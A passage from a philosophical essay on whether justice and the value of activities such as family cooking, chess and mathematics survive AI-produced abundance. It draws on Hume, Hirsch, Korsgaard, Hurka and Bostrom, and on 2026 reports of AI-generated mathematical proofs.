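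His replacement comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It has three conditions. First, several stable arrangements must be possible, where an arrangement is stable if anyone who departed from it alone would do worse. Second, each of these arrangements must give somebody less than she would most like. Third, everyone must know that everyone is rational and is keeping to an arrangement in which nobody gets what she would most like.

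Suppose two choirs share a hall with ten free evenings a month. Each can ask for three, five or seven evenings, and if the requests add up to more than ten, the caretaker gives neither choir any. The stable arrangements are seven and three, three and seven, and five each. Each choir would prefer seven. If they have settled on five each, a choir that switched to seven would get none, and one that switched to three would get only three. Each gives up two evenings so that the other can sing too, and *The circumstances of justice* treats this kind of mutual sacrifice as what justice requires.

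If two choirs share a hall and an AI builds a second one, both can sing whenever they like and neither has to give anything up. But a second hall does not help if both want to sing in the cathedral because their grandparents sang there. Abundance resolves such conflicts only if everyone can have what they most want at the same time, which may be impossible however much there is of everything else.

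It can also fail when people are perfectly kind. Tebble recounts Vanderschraaf's version of an example from the philosopher C. D. Broad, in which selfless angels survive a shipwreck with very little food. Each is tempted to leave all the food for the others, but if they all do so, they will starve. So they have to agree on how to divide it, although none of them wants any for herself.

### What would still be scarce

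The economist Fred Hirsch called goods like the cathedral *positional*. His book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), as quoted in Donald Hirsch's *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on*, applies the term to anything that is scarce "in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or becomes crowded as more people use it. The book's chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* argues that no amount of economic growth can satisfy people's desires for social distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership.

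Suppose that five households want the two houses on a lake, and that each would pay up to half its wealth for one.

| Household | Wealth now | Most it would pay | Wealth after a tenfold rise | Most it would pay then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $250,000 | $5,000,000 | $2,500,000 |
| B | $400,000 | $200,000 | $4,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| C | $300,000 | $150,000 | $3,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
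| D | $200,000 | $100,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| E | $100,000 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |

A and B now get the houses for just over $150,000 each, which is enough to outbid C. After everyone's wealth has risen tenfold, A and B still get them, for just over $1,500,000 each. The other three can buy ten times as much of anything whose price has not risen, but they still cannot get a house by the lake. If all five were equally rich, there would still be only two houses. They would all bid the same amount, and would need a lottery or a rota to decide who got to live there.

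Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, objects that Hirsch defines positional goods far too broadly and never shows why people shouldn't just learn to live with the scarcity of such goods. Both complaints have some force. A university degree, one of Hirsch's main examples, helps its holder outrank other applicants, but she may also have learned some chemistry while earning it, and a machine could teach chemistry to everyone. But people who have learned to live with the shortage of lake houses still need a fair way to decide who gets one.

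Some things, such as rank and human attention, would stay scarce even if a superintelligence could make anything that can be made. If a thousand people run a race, only a hundred can finish in the top tenth, however fast they all are. People could organise more races, but part of the appeal of winning is that others care about the result, and their attention is limited. If everyone is awake for sixteen hours a day and attends to one person at a time, the average person can receive at most sixteen hours of attention a day. An AI could listen to anyone at any hour, and often that would be enough. But a boy who wants his father to watch him dive does not get what he wants if a machine watches instead.

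Particular places are scarce for a similar reason. An AI might build a perfect copy of the village where a woman's parents are buried, but they would not be buried in the copy. The love of a particular person is even scarcer, though it raises no question of fair shares, because nobody owes it to anyone. Two men who want to marry the same woman can treat her or each other unjustly, but the one she turns down has not been denied anything he was owed.

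Political authority matters most to justice. A town has to choose one side of the road for everyone to drive on. In an electorate of a million, an equal vote is a millionth of the total, however rich the voters are. People who disagree could move apart and live under separate laws, but this would not satisfy a faith that wants no temples anywhere. Even after separating, people would have to decide who tells the superintelligence what to do.

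### Which parts of justice need scarcity

Property rules depend most on scarcity. Hume thinks people should keep what they make and leave it to their children, because this encourages useful work. If machines did all the work, that reason would disappear. Hume also claims that when goods are abundant, a person who loses something can always reach for a replacement. That is false of a wedding ring or a diary, so some property would still make sense.

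Fair shares of food, medicine and ordinary housing would stop being an issue once everyone had enough of them, but producing enough for everyone would not guarantee that. Hume admitted in 1751 that nature, improved by human work, already provided enough to give everyone the necessities and most of the comforts of life if people divided it equally. He rejected equal division because differences in skill and effort would soon upset it and preventing this would take tyrannical supervision. He also rejected giving the most to the most virtuous, because people cannot agree on who they are, though he thought this rule would have a place under an infinitely intelligent ruler. Some of these objections would weaken if people no longer had to work, or if a machine could judge merit better than they can. A superintelligence might therefore make more demanding rules of justice workable, but people would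 still need fair ways to share out positional goods.

Equal standing, meaning that nobody is at the mercy of another person's goodwill, does not depend on scarcity, but on Hume's account it does depend on power. He imagines rational creatures too weak ever to resist people or make them feel their resentment. He says people ought to treat these creatures gently but would owe them no justice, and the creatures could own nothing except by permission. Human beings could stand in the same relation to a superintelligence, or to the few people who controlled it. *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection* (Sugden, 2021) discusses Vanderschraaf's related charge that theories like Hume's deny the benefits of justice to people who cannot contribute to what cooperation produces, a group that would include nearly everyone if machines produced everything.

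Hope (2010) defends Hume by denying that he builds mutual advantage into the circumstances of justice, but Hume's passage about the weak creatures is still hard to accept. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid replied that justice would be extremely useful to the creatures themselves. Estlund's distinction also applies, because the interests of the powerful may explain which rules emerge without settling which rules would be just. If a woman has all the food she wants but no vote, and others can move her out of her home whenever they like, more food will not resolve her complaint. She still has a claim to equal standing despite the abundance, but if she has also lost the power to press it, she depends on others to respect it.

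Redress for past wrongs depends on what people did, and later wealth cannot change that. If officials stole a family's farm in 1950, a cheque would mean little to grandchildren who can already have anything money buys. They might still want that particular farm back, or want the government to admit the theft.

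## Practices whose value depends on being needed

Abundance would make many activities unnecessary, though people could still do them. A father could still cook for his children after every kitchen had a machine that produced perfect meals instantly, like the replicators in Sharpe's example. If he cooks only to feed them, the machine does that for him and he should be glad of the rest. But suppose he thinks that cooking for his family is good for its own sake. Many people in his place would probably feel that the machine had taken something away from them, which is puzzling because they could still cook for their children just as before. Either they would be mistaken, or something can be good for its own sake even though that goodness depends on its being useful.

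### Good for its own sake, on a condition

In *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that philosophers often confuse two distinctions. One is between ends and means, or final and instrumental value. The other is between things that are good in themselves and things that get their goodness from elsewhere. Because these distinctions are separate, a thing can be an end even if its goodness depends on its circumstances. Her examples include mink coats, handsome china and enamelled frying pans. People who own a beautiful frying pan may value it for more than its use in frying, but nobody would care about it in a world where nobody fried anything.

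In *Rethinking intrinsic value*, Kagan (1998) suggests that a thing's value as an end may sometimes depend partly on its instrumental value. His best-known example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. In passages quoted in Tucker's *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Kagan says that the world is richer for the pen's existence, and that without its history as an instrument the pen would probably have no value as an end. He is tentative, writing mostly of what "we might" want to say. Tucker also lists a racing car and culinary skills among Kagan's examples.

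Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, agree that a thing's relations to other things can give it value for its own sake. Their examples are a dress that people value because Princess Diana owned it and a wilderness that people value because nobody has touched it. But they think Korsgaard's main argument, that ends get their value from the people who choose them, misses the point, because what confers value on a thing is a separate matter from which of its features make it valuable. Similarly, in chess, the position on the board makes a move legal, although the rules exist only because people agreed on them. If the father's choosing to cook were all that mattered, the machine could not reduce the value of his cooking as long as he kept choosing it. The machine threatens that value only if being useful is one of the features that make his cooking valuable.

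The examples also have different implications for the father. Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation with his pen in 1863, and no later invention can change that. If family cooking is valuable in the same way as the pen, the dinners of the past thirty years keep their value when the machine arrives, and so does the dented pot. Cooking skills might be valuable for what they enable a person to do, and the father could still feed his children if the machine broke down. Korsgaard's frying pan fits his worry better, because she ties its value to the role such things play in people's lives.

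Being useful is different from being needed, so even the frying pan does not quite explain the father's loss. An activity is useful if it produces something good, and needed if the good thing would be missing without it. The father's soup feeds his children just as well after the machine arrives, but they would have eaten anyway. Korsgaard observes that people who want mink coats would not exchange them for plastic parkas, even if the parkas kept out the cold better. So a better way of keeping warm would not reduce the coat's value, though a world without cold might. By the same reasoning, a pill that abolished hunger would threaten the value of home cooking more than a machine that cooked better would.

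To explain why the father feels a loss, the theory therefore has to include the claim that some practices are good for their own sake only while somebody needs them. The coats, pens and pans are not examples of this, but looking after people can be. A mother sits up all night with a feverish toddler to check his breathing. If a monitor could check it perfectly and wake her in time, she could still sit with him, and she would love him no less. But he would no longer rely on her to stay awake, and that reliance was plausibly part of what made the vigil good for its own sake.

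### Whether only the cooking itself counts

Early in the twentieth century, G. E. Moore defended the view that a thing's intrinsic value, its value for its own sake, depends only on what the thing is like in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes his test for such value, which is to imagine the thing existing in complete isolation and ask whether its existence would be good. The father's hour at the stove, with its attention, pleasure and affection, passes or fails this test whether or not there is a machine in the kitchen. On Moore's view, the machine lowers only the instrumental value of the cooking, and the father has mistaken this for a loss of intrinsic value.

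A follower of Moore can take the father's feeling more seriously by suggesting that the good thing was the larger fact that a father was feeding children who relied on him. That fact includes the children's need, so it can pass the test, and the machine ends it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reject this approach for objects. In their view, if it is good that a wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is valuable, so the value of the fact cannot explain the value of the wilderness. This objection is weaker against cooking, because cooking is an event and so is much closer to a fact than a wilderness is.

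Another of their objections does apply here. The philosopher Ingmar Persson suggested to them that the value lies in the fact that a thing has a certain property, such as the fact that the dress belonged to Diana. They doubt that anyone values that fact. The father is glad to meet his children's need, but it would be even odder for him to think it good that they would go hungry without him.

Tucker argues that the pen and the coat cannot have value for their own sakes. If the pen is valuable because it was useful, and it was useful because its result was good, then its value comes from the value of that result. Tucker thinks this disqualifies it on every account of final value that Kagan and his allies have offered. He concludes that such things have *sentimental value*, which is their power to stir people's feelings and is always value for a particular person. He does not mean they are unimportant.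 If he is right, and the cooking no longer moves the father once nobody needs it, the father loses something, but a neighbour who never cared for cooking does not.

One could reply that need is a background condition, not what makes the cooking good. A match lights because someone strikes it, although it would not light without oxygen. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen mention that the philosopher Jonathan Dancy draws a similar distinction between features that make a thing valuable and features that allow them to do so. The father's care might make his cooking good, but only while somebody needs dinner. Tucker would probably not accept this reply, because he holds that a thing is valuable because of anything that even partly explains its value.

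If facts outside a thing can affect its value, we have to say which facts count. *Intrinsic value and intrinsic properties* (Parsons, 2016) shows that if they all count, everything is valuable. Suppose it is good that chocolate exists. Then it is also good that there are things with the property of existing in a world that contains chocolate. But everything has that property, including a lump of carob. Being needed avoids this problem because only some activities are needed.

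### Choosing the hard way

Several philosophers explain the value of activities without appealing to need. Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978) defends the insect in Aesop's fable who played all summer while the ant worked. Thomas Hurka sets out Suits's definition of a game in his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*. A player pursues a goal that makes sense apart from the game, such as standing on top of a mountain. The rules forbid easier ways of reaching it, such as taking a helicopter, and the player accepts them because they make the activity possible. A farmer who harvests by hand only because he can't afford a harvester is not playing a game, since he would rather use the machine.

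By this definition, the machine could turn family cooking into a game. Without it, the father peels potatoes because he has no easier way of getting them peeled. Once he has the machine, he still aims to put dinner on the table, but cooking by hand means following a rule against using it. He is playing a game if he accepts that rule for the sake of cooking, but not if he cooks because his daughter prefers his soup, since making it himself is the only way to give her what she wants. Suits imagined a similar case in a utopia, where a character can order houses by telepathy but builds them himself because carpentry takes more skill. He thought that people who had everything they needed would mainly play games, and concluded that playing them is the highest good.

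Hurka thinks that many other things are as good as games, but agrees that playing good games is valuable in itself, mainly because they are difficult. He thinks building up a business is an achievement and tying a shoelace normally isn't, largely because building a business is harder. He also appeals to Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine, which gives people the pleasure of any activity by stimulating their brains. Someone plugged into it may believe she is curing cancer, but she achieves nothing. Hurka infers that it is good for people to actually achieve their goals in the world.

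He offers a simple model for measuring this good. Each goal a person achieves (other than by luck) counts for one unit, plus one more for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Suppose a Sunday dinner consists of a roast and an apple pie. To make the roast, the father has to season the meat and time the oven, and to make the pie, he has to roll the pastry and stew the apples.

- The four smallest tasks count for one unit each, which makes 4.
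- The roast and the pie count for three units each, one for itself and two for the tasks beneath it, which makes 6.
- The dinner counts for one unit plus six for everything beneath it, which makes 7.

The dinner he makes by hand scores 17 in total. If he asks the machine for the same dinner, the request counts for 1 and the dinner for 2, so the total is 3. Whether anyone needed the dinner doesn't affect the score, so the handmade version scores 17 whether or not a machine is available.

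The model gives less support to everyday cooking. Hurka says that a good game has to be reasonably difficult in absolute terms, which is why rock, paper, scissors is not a very good one. Boiling pasta is not difficult in that sense, even if it is harder than pressing a button. His account therefore gives people a reason to keep making the Sunday roast but little reason to keep boiling pasta, and much of family cooking is closer to boiling pasta.

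Hurka adds that an activity gains further value when people choose it for the property that makes it good. A tired parent without a machine cooks because the children are hungry. Parents who still cook after the machine arrives are more likely to do it because they enjoy the challenge, so in this respect the machine would make their cooking more valuable. This surprising result suggests that Hurka has described a different good from the one the father misses. Hurka says the value of a game lies entirely in the process because its goal is trivial, but feeding children is not a trivial goal.

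Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) also rests the value of achievement on difficulty. For her, an achievement is a difficult process that competently brings about a product, and it can be valuable even if the product is worth nothing. A process is difficult because of the effort it requires. A machine that makes puff pastry doesn't reduce the effort of making it by hand. But if brain editing made pastry effortless for everyone to make, making it would stop being an achievement. On Bradford's account, people who value achievement should worry more about their work becoming too easy than about nobody needing what they make.

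Games might also lose their appeal. In his Astral Codex Ten review of *Deep Utopia*, Scott Alexander imagines a computer that could use a person's genes and training to predict exactly how much she will be able to lift, and asks whether weightlifting would still be a sport. The lifting would be as hard as ever, so Hurka and Bradford could still count it as an achievement, but competitions might not be very exciting to watch or win.

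In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre describes goods *internal* to a practice, which people can get only by taking part in that practice or one very like it. A child who plays chess only to win sweets has every reason to cheat, because sweets are an external good and he doesn't care how he gets them. Once he values the skill and imagination that chess demands, he would deprive only himself by cheating. Similarly, a machine can make someone dinner but can't give them the satisfaction of learning to get a sauce right.

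But MacIntyre also counts farming and architecture as practices, and their standards depend partly on what people need from them, since a good barn has to keep the rain off. Cooking is similar. First Things' *Sense, Society, Skill* quotes the writer Arnold Pacey, who says that a cook who doesn't enjoy the colours, textures and scents of food never becomes skilled, but that the social purpose of meals also motivates cooks. If nobody needed feeding, cooks would still have standards, but these might shift towards whatever impresses other cooks.

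The philosopher Albert Borgmann calls cooking a meal, tending a garden and making music "focal practices". *Art, Focal Practice, and the Culture of the Table* (2013) explains his view that such practices take effort and discipline, and that these matter because they lead people to pay respectful attention to something other than themselves. This account fits the Tuesday pasta better than Hurka's does, since a person can pay close attention to something easy. On this account, the father's cooking also keeps all its value, provided he goes on doing it.

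### Shallow and deep redundancy

If a machine only cooks, the father still has plenty of other ways to be useful, but Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is about a world where he has almost none. According to Hammerton's review of the book, Bostrom distinguishes *shallow redundancy*, in which machines do nearly all paid work, from *deep redundancy*, in which they are also better at almost anything people might do for themselves. Under shallow redundancy, a chef who loses her job to a machine can still cook for friends, and Bostrom thinks a culture that educated people for leisure would go a long way towards solving her problem. Hammerton finds this persuasive, especially because Bostrom supports it with historical precedents. Under deep redundancy, her friends would not need her cooking either, because machines would cook better for them than she could.

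Bostrom tests this idea on leisure activities. Nobody can get fit by sending someone else to the gym, but if nanobots kept a runner fit overnight, her only reasons to run would be the view, the company and the pleasure of running. In his shopping example, an AI that knew a woman's taste better than she did could choose the coat she would have found after an afternoon of looking, or a better one, so she would have no practical reason to look.

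Parenting, which he also considers, is harder to make redundant. A child who wakes from a nightmare needs his mother because she is his mother, even if a machine would be better at comforting him. A machine might be calmer than any parent at three in the morning and better at teaching a child to read, but parents ought to hand the job over for that reason only if they were just a means to the child's health and education. Machines could still take over much of the practical work through which parents and children now come to know each other.

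Bostrom has to explain how life could be meaningful if people are no longer needed. He concedes that such a life would lack something on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning in life. According to Hammerton, Metz thinks a crucial part of a meaningful life is being oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value. Bostrom suggests that loving the good might be enough, and he develops this suggestion into his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". Hammerton accepts that the theory is plausible but complains that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. The complaint is serious because a rival like Metz's could imply that people lose meaning when nobody needs what they do.

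It is less clear that Metz's condition fails in a world of deep redundancy. Hammerton reasons that people can no longer produce value if their effort is entirely redundant, but they can still produce value in the ordinary sense, even though the world would be no worse off if they stopped. For example, a firefighter who carries a child out of a burning house has saved him, even if a colleague behind her would otherwise have done it.

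Nobody would admire a firefighter who told a faster colleague to stand back so that she could do the rescuing herself. Someone who insists on doing a job that a machine could do better is in a similar position, and how much this matters depends on what is at stake. A father can reasonably serve his family slightly lumpy soup when a machine could make it better, but a surgeon cannot reasonably operate because she finds it meaningful if a machine would give the patient a better chance. So people would have the least freedom to keep doing the work that matters most to others, which may be the work they would miss most.

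Another objection to Bostrom is that meaning depends on work, so even shallow redundancy would be a disaster. This is implausible if "work" means paid jobs, since many retired people and full-time parents lead meaningful lives. But many of them also have somebody who relies on them, and having a job is one of the most common ways to be relied on. If that is what people value in their work, the objection applies more strongly to deep redundancy than to the loss of jobs. Astral Codex Ten points out that most people today are not transforming society and are "just sort of getting by", but people who are getting by still usually do things that somebody would miss.

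A family would only have to buy one good machine to face the question about dinner, although Hammerton also says many readers may doubt whether deep redundancy deserves so much attention, since it depends on such futuristic technology.

### The father's reasons, one by one

The father has at least four reasons for cooking, and the machine affects each of them differently.

| Reason | Without the machine | With the machine |
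|---|---|---|
| Hunger | The children will not eat unless someone cooks | His meals still feed them, but they do not need him to cook |
| Skill | He gets better at something difficult | Survives, mostly for dishes that are hard to make |
| Affection | He gives them his time, and they rely on him | The gift survives, but they no longer rely on him for dinner |
| Shared custom | Everyone eats together, partly because the food is there | Survives if the family decides to keep it |

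Affection is the most complicated of the four. When a father has to cook, his children may not be able to tell how much he does it out of love and how much out of duty. Once a machine can cook, a dinner he makes by hand is plainly something he chose to do for them. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say that people may value an original painting over a copy because of its connection with the artist. A child may value her father's soup in the same way. If she does, she needs him again, because the machine's soup would lack that connection.

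But that depends on her wanting it. The machine's meals are perfect, unlike his. If the children would rather have the machine's pizza and eat his stew to please him, they are doing him a kindness, and he would find it hard to keep thinking of dinner as something he does for them. A parent who used to cook because he cares about his children might then stop for the same reason.

Eating together has a different weakness. While the father cooks one meal, everyone comes to the table at seven because that is when there is food. Once each person can have any dish at any time, the family can still eat together, but somebody has to insist on it, and a teenager with other plans has a better excuse to be absent. People kept playing chess after computers surpassed them, but family dinners are harder to keep up because they need most of the family rather than one willing opponent.

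Because of the machine, the children no longer need his cooking, so they rely on him in one less way. The other goods survive as long as he and his family want them. How much he loses depends on how much being relied on meant to him. A man who cooks mainly because he loves cooking may hardly notice. A widowed grandmother whose family depends on her for one last thing, Sunday dinner, could lose nearly everything she valued in it, even if they all still came and finished their food.

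## Chess, mathematics and writing once machines do them better

Machines have been better than people at chess for almost thirty years. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, and people went on playing. Chess.com, the largest website for online chess, announced its hundred-millionth member in December 2022, though that figure counts accounts, many of them idle. Chess also got a boost from the 2020 lockdowns and from *The Queen's Gambit*, a popular Netflix series about a chess prodigy released that autumn. Still, chess shows that people don't always give up a practice once a machine does it better.

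The survival of chess is weak evidence about cooking, because nobody ever needed the result of a chess game. The kind of chess that did give the human player a job to do fared worse. *The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026), a dialogue between two mathematicians, describes the early "centaur" tournaments, in which a person and a computer played as a team. Before long, teams tended to lose whenever the person overruled the computer, and such tournaments are now rare. The rules of ordinary chess forbid help from a computer, as Suits's account of games suggests they must.

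The board game Go was harder for computers than chess, but in March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. Lee said afterwards, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more." He retired in November 2019, telling the news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player, there was an entity nobody could defeat. He had lost the chance to be the best, which is a positional good like the house by the lake, and which most Go players never had. Loss of need or difficulty doesn't explain his retirement, because nobody had needed his victories and Go was as hard as ever.

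Other professionals kept playing and got better. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They measured each move's quality by using a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after the program's preferred move. Quality had barely changed in 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo. Players also left familiar sequences earlier and more successfully. Before AlphaGo, moves that left familiar sequences scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. The gap afterwards was 0.09 points.

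Players may have memorised some of the program's moves, but moves that differed from the program's choice improved too, so memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so something else could have contributed. If AI did cause the improvement, its effect was the opposite of the decline in skill that the detection tool may have caused among endoscopists. This may be because Go players study with the program and then have to play without it.

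### Mathematics in November 2026

Mathematics is a harder test than chess or Go because other people want the results. Other mathematicians can build on a proven theorem, and sometimes physicists or engineers can use it.

In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics test from the research institute Epoch AI. Those problems had known answers, but on 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on open problems, produced by a model it has not released. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results.

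Mathematicians have checked only some of this work. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen more. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal verification. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

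Even a proof that passes the computer's check may leave people unsure what it proves. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge, which found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. In November five physicists accepted another OpenAI proof, about the theory behind particle physics, after checking that the code addressed the right question. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

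The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and found every step valid. "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," said Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

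Machines now find some proofs that people could not, but they often explain them badly. Whether this leaves mathematicians with less to do depends on what mathematics is for.

### Theorems or understanding

William Thurston, another Fields medallist, answered that question in a 1994 essay that The New Indian Express quotes. He said mathematicians succeed if their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics, and denied that they have a quota of theorems.

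Two of Alpöge's earlier results with AI show the difference, because only the first was much of a success by Thurston's measure. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on the Guardian's reporting, reports how Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney described them. In July Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. Mathematicians soon understood it and saw that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. The second result, a month later, was a huge advance on Hadamard matrices, which are grids of plus and minus ones with a special pattern, but it gave no clue to how anyone could have found it.

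Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, says in the same article that the ideas in the AI proofs she has seen are hard to find, and that someone now has to make the proofs clearer. That would give mathematicians a new role, but only until machines could explain their own proofs clearly, which may not take long.

But many mathematicians did care about getting there first. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed out a major result of their own because of rumours that an AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many problems computers cannot efficiently find even fairly good approximate answers. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist in Edinburgh, had ten problems he dreamed of seeing solved in his career. GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk.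 To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* (2026) reports that OpenAI probably solved eight of them in October. The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin found sixteen problems from his own area among the results. According to Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?*, he said he cried so hard that he woke his daughter. He recovered quickly, and told the Guardian that if your house is destroyed you will of course cry, but you can still build another just as beautiful.

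Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for most of her career when an AI produced one. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reproduces her first messages about it in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She says that nobody could read the proof without an AI's help and that its central construction is "some alien craziness". She still thinks there may be a proof by a more natural method. If she keeps looking for it, she will be looking for something other than the answer, which she already has. She also imagines a future that would be heavenly for people with creative ideas, because AI could help them check and carry out those ideas.

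Mint reports that Richard Borcherds, also a Fields medallist, admits AI is already better than he is at almost everything he does. He expects people to carry on with mathematics anyway, as they have with chess. The comparison works for someone who enjoys puzzles. Mint's columnist remembers the thrill of working out, as a schoolboy, how to make four equilateral triangles from six matchsticks, and says it did not matter whether he was the first to solve it or the last. The comparison works less well for research, because only one person or machine can be first to settle a conjecture, while chess players can always start a new game.

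### An argument that people will still want mathematicians

Koberda and Kontorovich wrote their dialogue for doctoral students who keep hearing that they should leave mathematics while they can. To test the advice, they grant its premise in the strongest form they can think of. Their "Solved Axiom" states that AI alone can solve any problem that a human and an AI can solve together. Neither believes this is true today. They also allow that the AI explains its work, and chooses what to work on next, better than any human could. Kontorovich argues that people would still want expert mathematicians in such a world, and his argument has three more axioms:

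- **Value Axiom:** on the whole, people who are capable of deep, extended thought have richer lives than people who are not. By "richer" he means more fulfilled, whatever happens to their income.
- **Training Axiom:** pure mathematics is one of the best ways to develop that ability.
- **Learning Axiom:** on the whole, people who want to learn deep mathematics will want to learn it from other people.

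If all three are true, some people will want human experts to teach them mathematics. Universities, or whatever replaces them, will then have a reason to employ those experts, even if nobody funds their research.

The evidence for the Learning Axiom is that children hated lessons over Zoom during the pandemic, and that online courses for huge audiences failed. Koberda points out that a sufficiently advanced AI might be better company than any teacher, so that even people who dislike AI would feel it understood them better than most of their friends do. Kontorovich replies that some people would learn very well from such a machine, but that most lack the drive to study alone and would be happier among others. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a student with such a machine might not feel alone, and lessons on Zoom are poor evidence of whether they would.

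Koberda has a more damaging objection to the other two axioms. In a solved world, he says, people could learn to think deeply in other ways. Much of the struggle in learning mathematics is unpleasant and inefficient, and some of it is a waste of time, so he asks why people should go through it if something else might serve the same goal as well. Kontorovich agrees that mathematics is not the only path, but says it is a good one that already exists, and cites Abraham Lincoln, who studied Euclid to learn what it means to demonstrate something. Koberda accepts this as a practical reason to use mathematics but remains uncomfortable. He is right to be, because the argument treats mathematics as a means to a certain kind of mind. If someone devised a better course in clear thinking, the Value Axiom would favour that course, and a person who loved prime numbers would have no grounds under the axiom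 to object.

To strengthen the case, Koberda proposes an "Epistemic Axiom": people must understand important subjects well enough to judge what machines produce. This would give people a practical need for mathematics again, because a society that relies on machine proofs would need citizens who could follow them. But it might not need many, and they might not have to study the most abstract mathematics, which Kontorovich thinks is the best training.

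Kontorovich thinks a database of correct theorems has no value if no human understands any of them, just as it would be pointless for an AI to write thousands of wonderful stories that nobody read. Even if a machine proves a theorem for somebody, she has to do the work of understanding it herself, much as a runner has to do her own running, unless brain editing becomes possible. On this view, people keep the most valuable part of mathematics, which is understanding it, even when machines take over producing it.

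The dialogue's title comes from its advice to students. Once a machine can write a flawless thesis, a thesis is no longer evidence that its author understands anything. Students should therefore learn a lot of mathematics and practise defending it aloud when people question them. Kontorovich compares using AI to do homework to taking a forklift to the gym to lift the weights.

The two disagree about whether the profession will last long enough for this to matter. Koberda fears that universities will close their mathematics departments one by one until nobody can restore the culture. Kontorovich expects some universities to keep theirs, do better than the rest, and change the others' minds.

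### Writing that someone stands behind

The philosopher Lisa Herzog defends academic writing along similar lines. A colleague had told her that scholars now feel like coal miners who know the pit is about to close. Herzog (2026) replies in *The text is not the product* that texts are almost always a means to something else, such as showing that the author knows certain facts, forming a bond with the reader, or opening one's soul. She argues that a university course exists to produce people who understand things and can think critically, and that their essays are a by-product. She asks why an employer would hire a graduate who had read an AI's summary of 500 pages instead of working through them.

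But her list includes jobs that a machine can do. Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on her post, suggests that AI could usefully write texts that only convey facts or help people solve problems. Much academic writing is of that kind. Herzog makes the same concession as Kontorovich. She used to believe that writing was the only way to learn to think, but now believes that in-depth conversation may partly serve the same purpose. If so, students could stop writing essays and still become the people she wants them to be.

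Another of her arguments does not have this weakness. She says the writer of a good text stands by the words out of care for them, and in some places people have lost their jobs or their lives for what they wrote, whereas an AI has nothing to lose. Even if a machine could one day care about something, a letter it wrote would not commit the person who sent it. A grandmother who gets a birthday poem wants to hear from her grandson, and a better poem from a machine would not give her that. Like the example of the child who prefers her father's soup, this argument applies only when people want something from a particular person, and few people care who wrote the instructions for a dishwasher.

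Herzog admits she may be clinging to her professional identity. She agrees with a biologist who commented that humanities departments could close even if AI cannot replace them, because too few people care about what they do.

### Need against difficulty

Hurka and Bradford hold that an achievement's value lies in its difficulty, so they would expect people to keep valuing chess and Go as long as the games stay hard, and players have done so. Mathematics will soon provide a sharper test. When Alpöge announced his proof, Alessandro Maria Masullo had already written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and mathematicians are still working through it. If it is correct, the machine's success did not make it any less difficult to write. On the difficulty-based account it is therefore just as great an achievement, even though nobody now needs it to know that the hypothesis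 is true.

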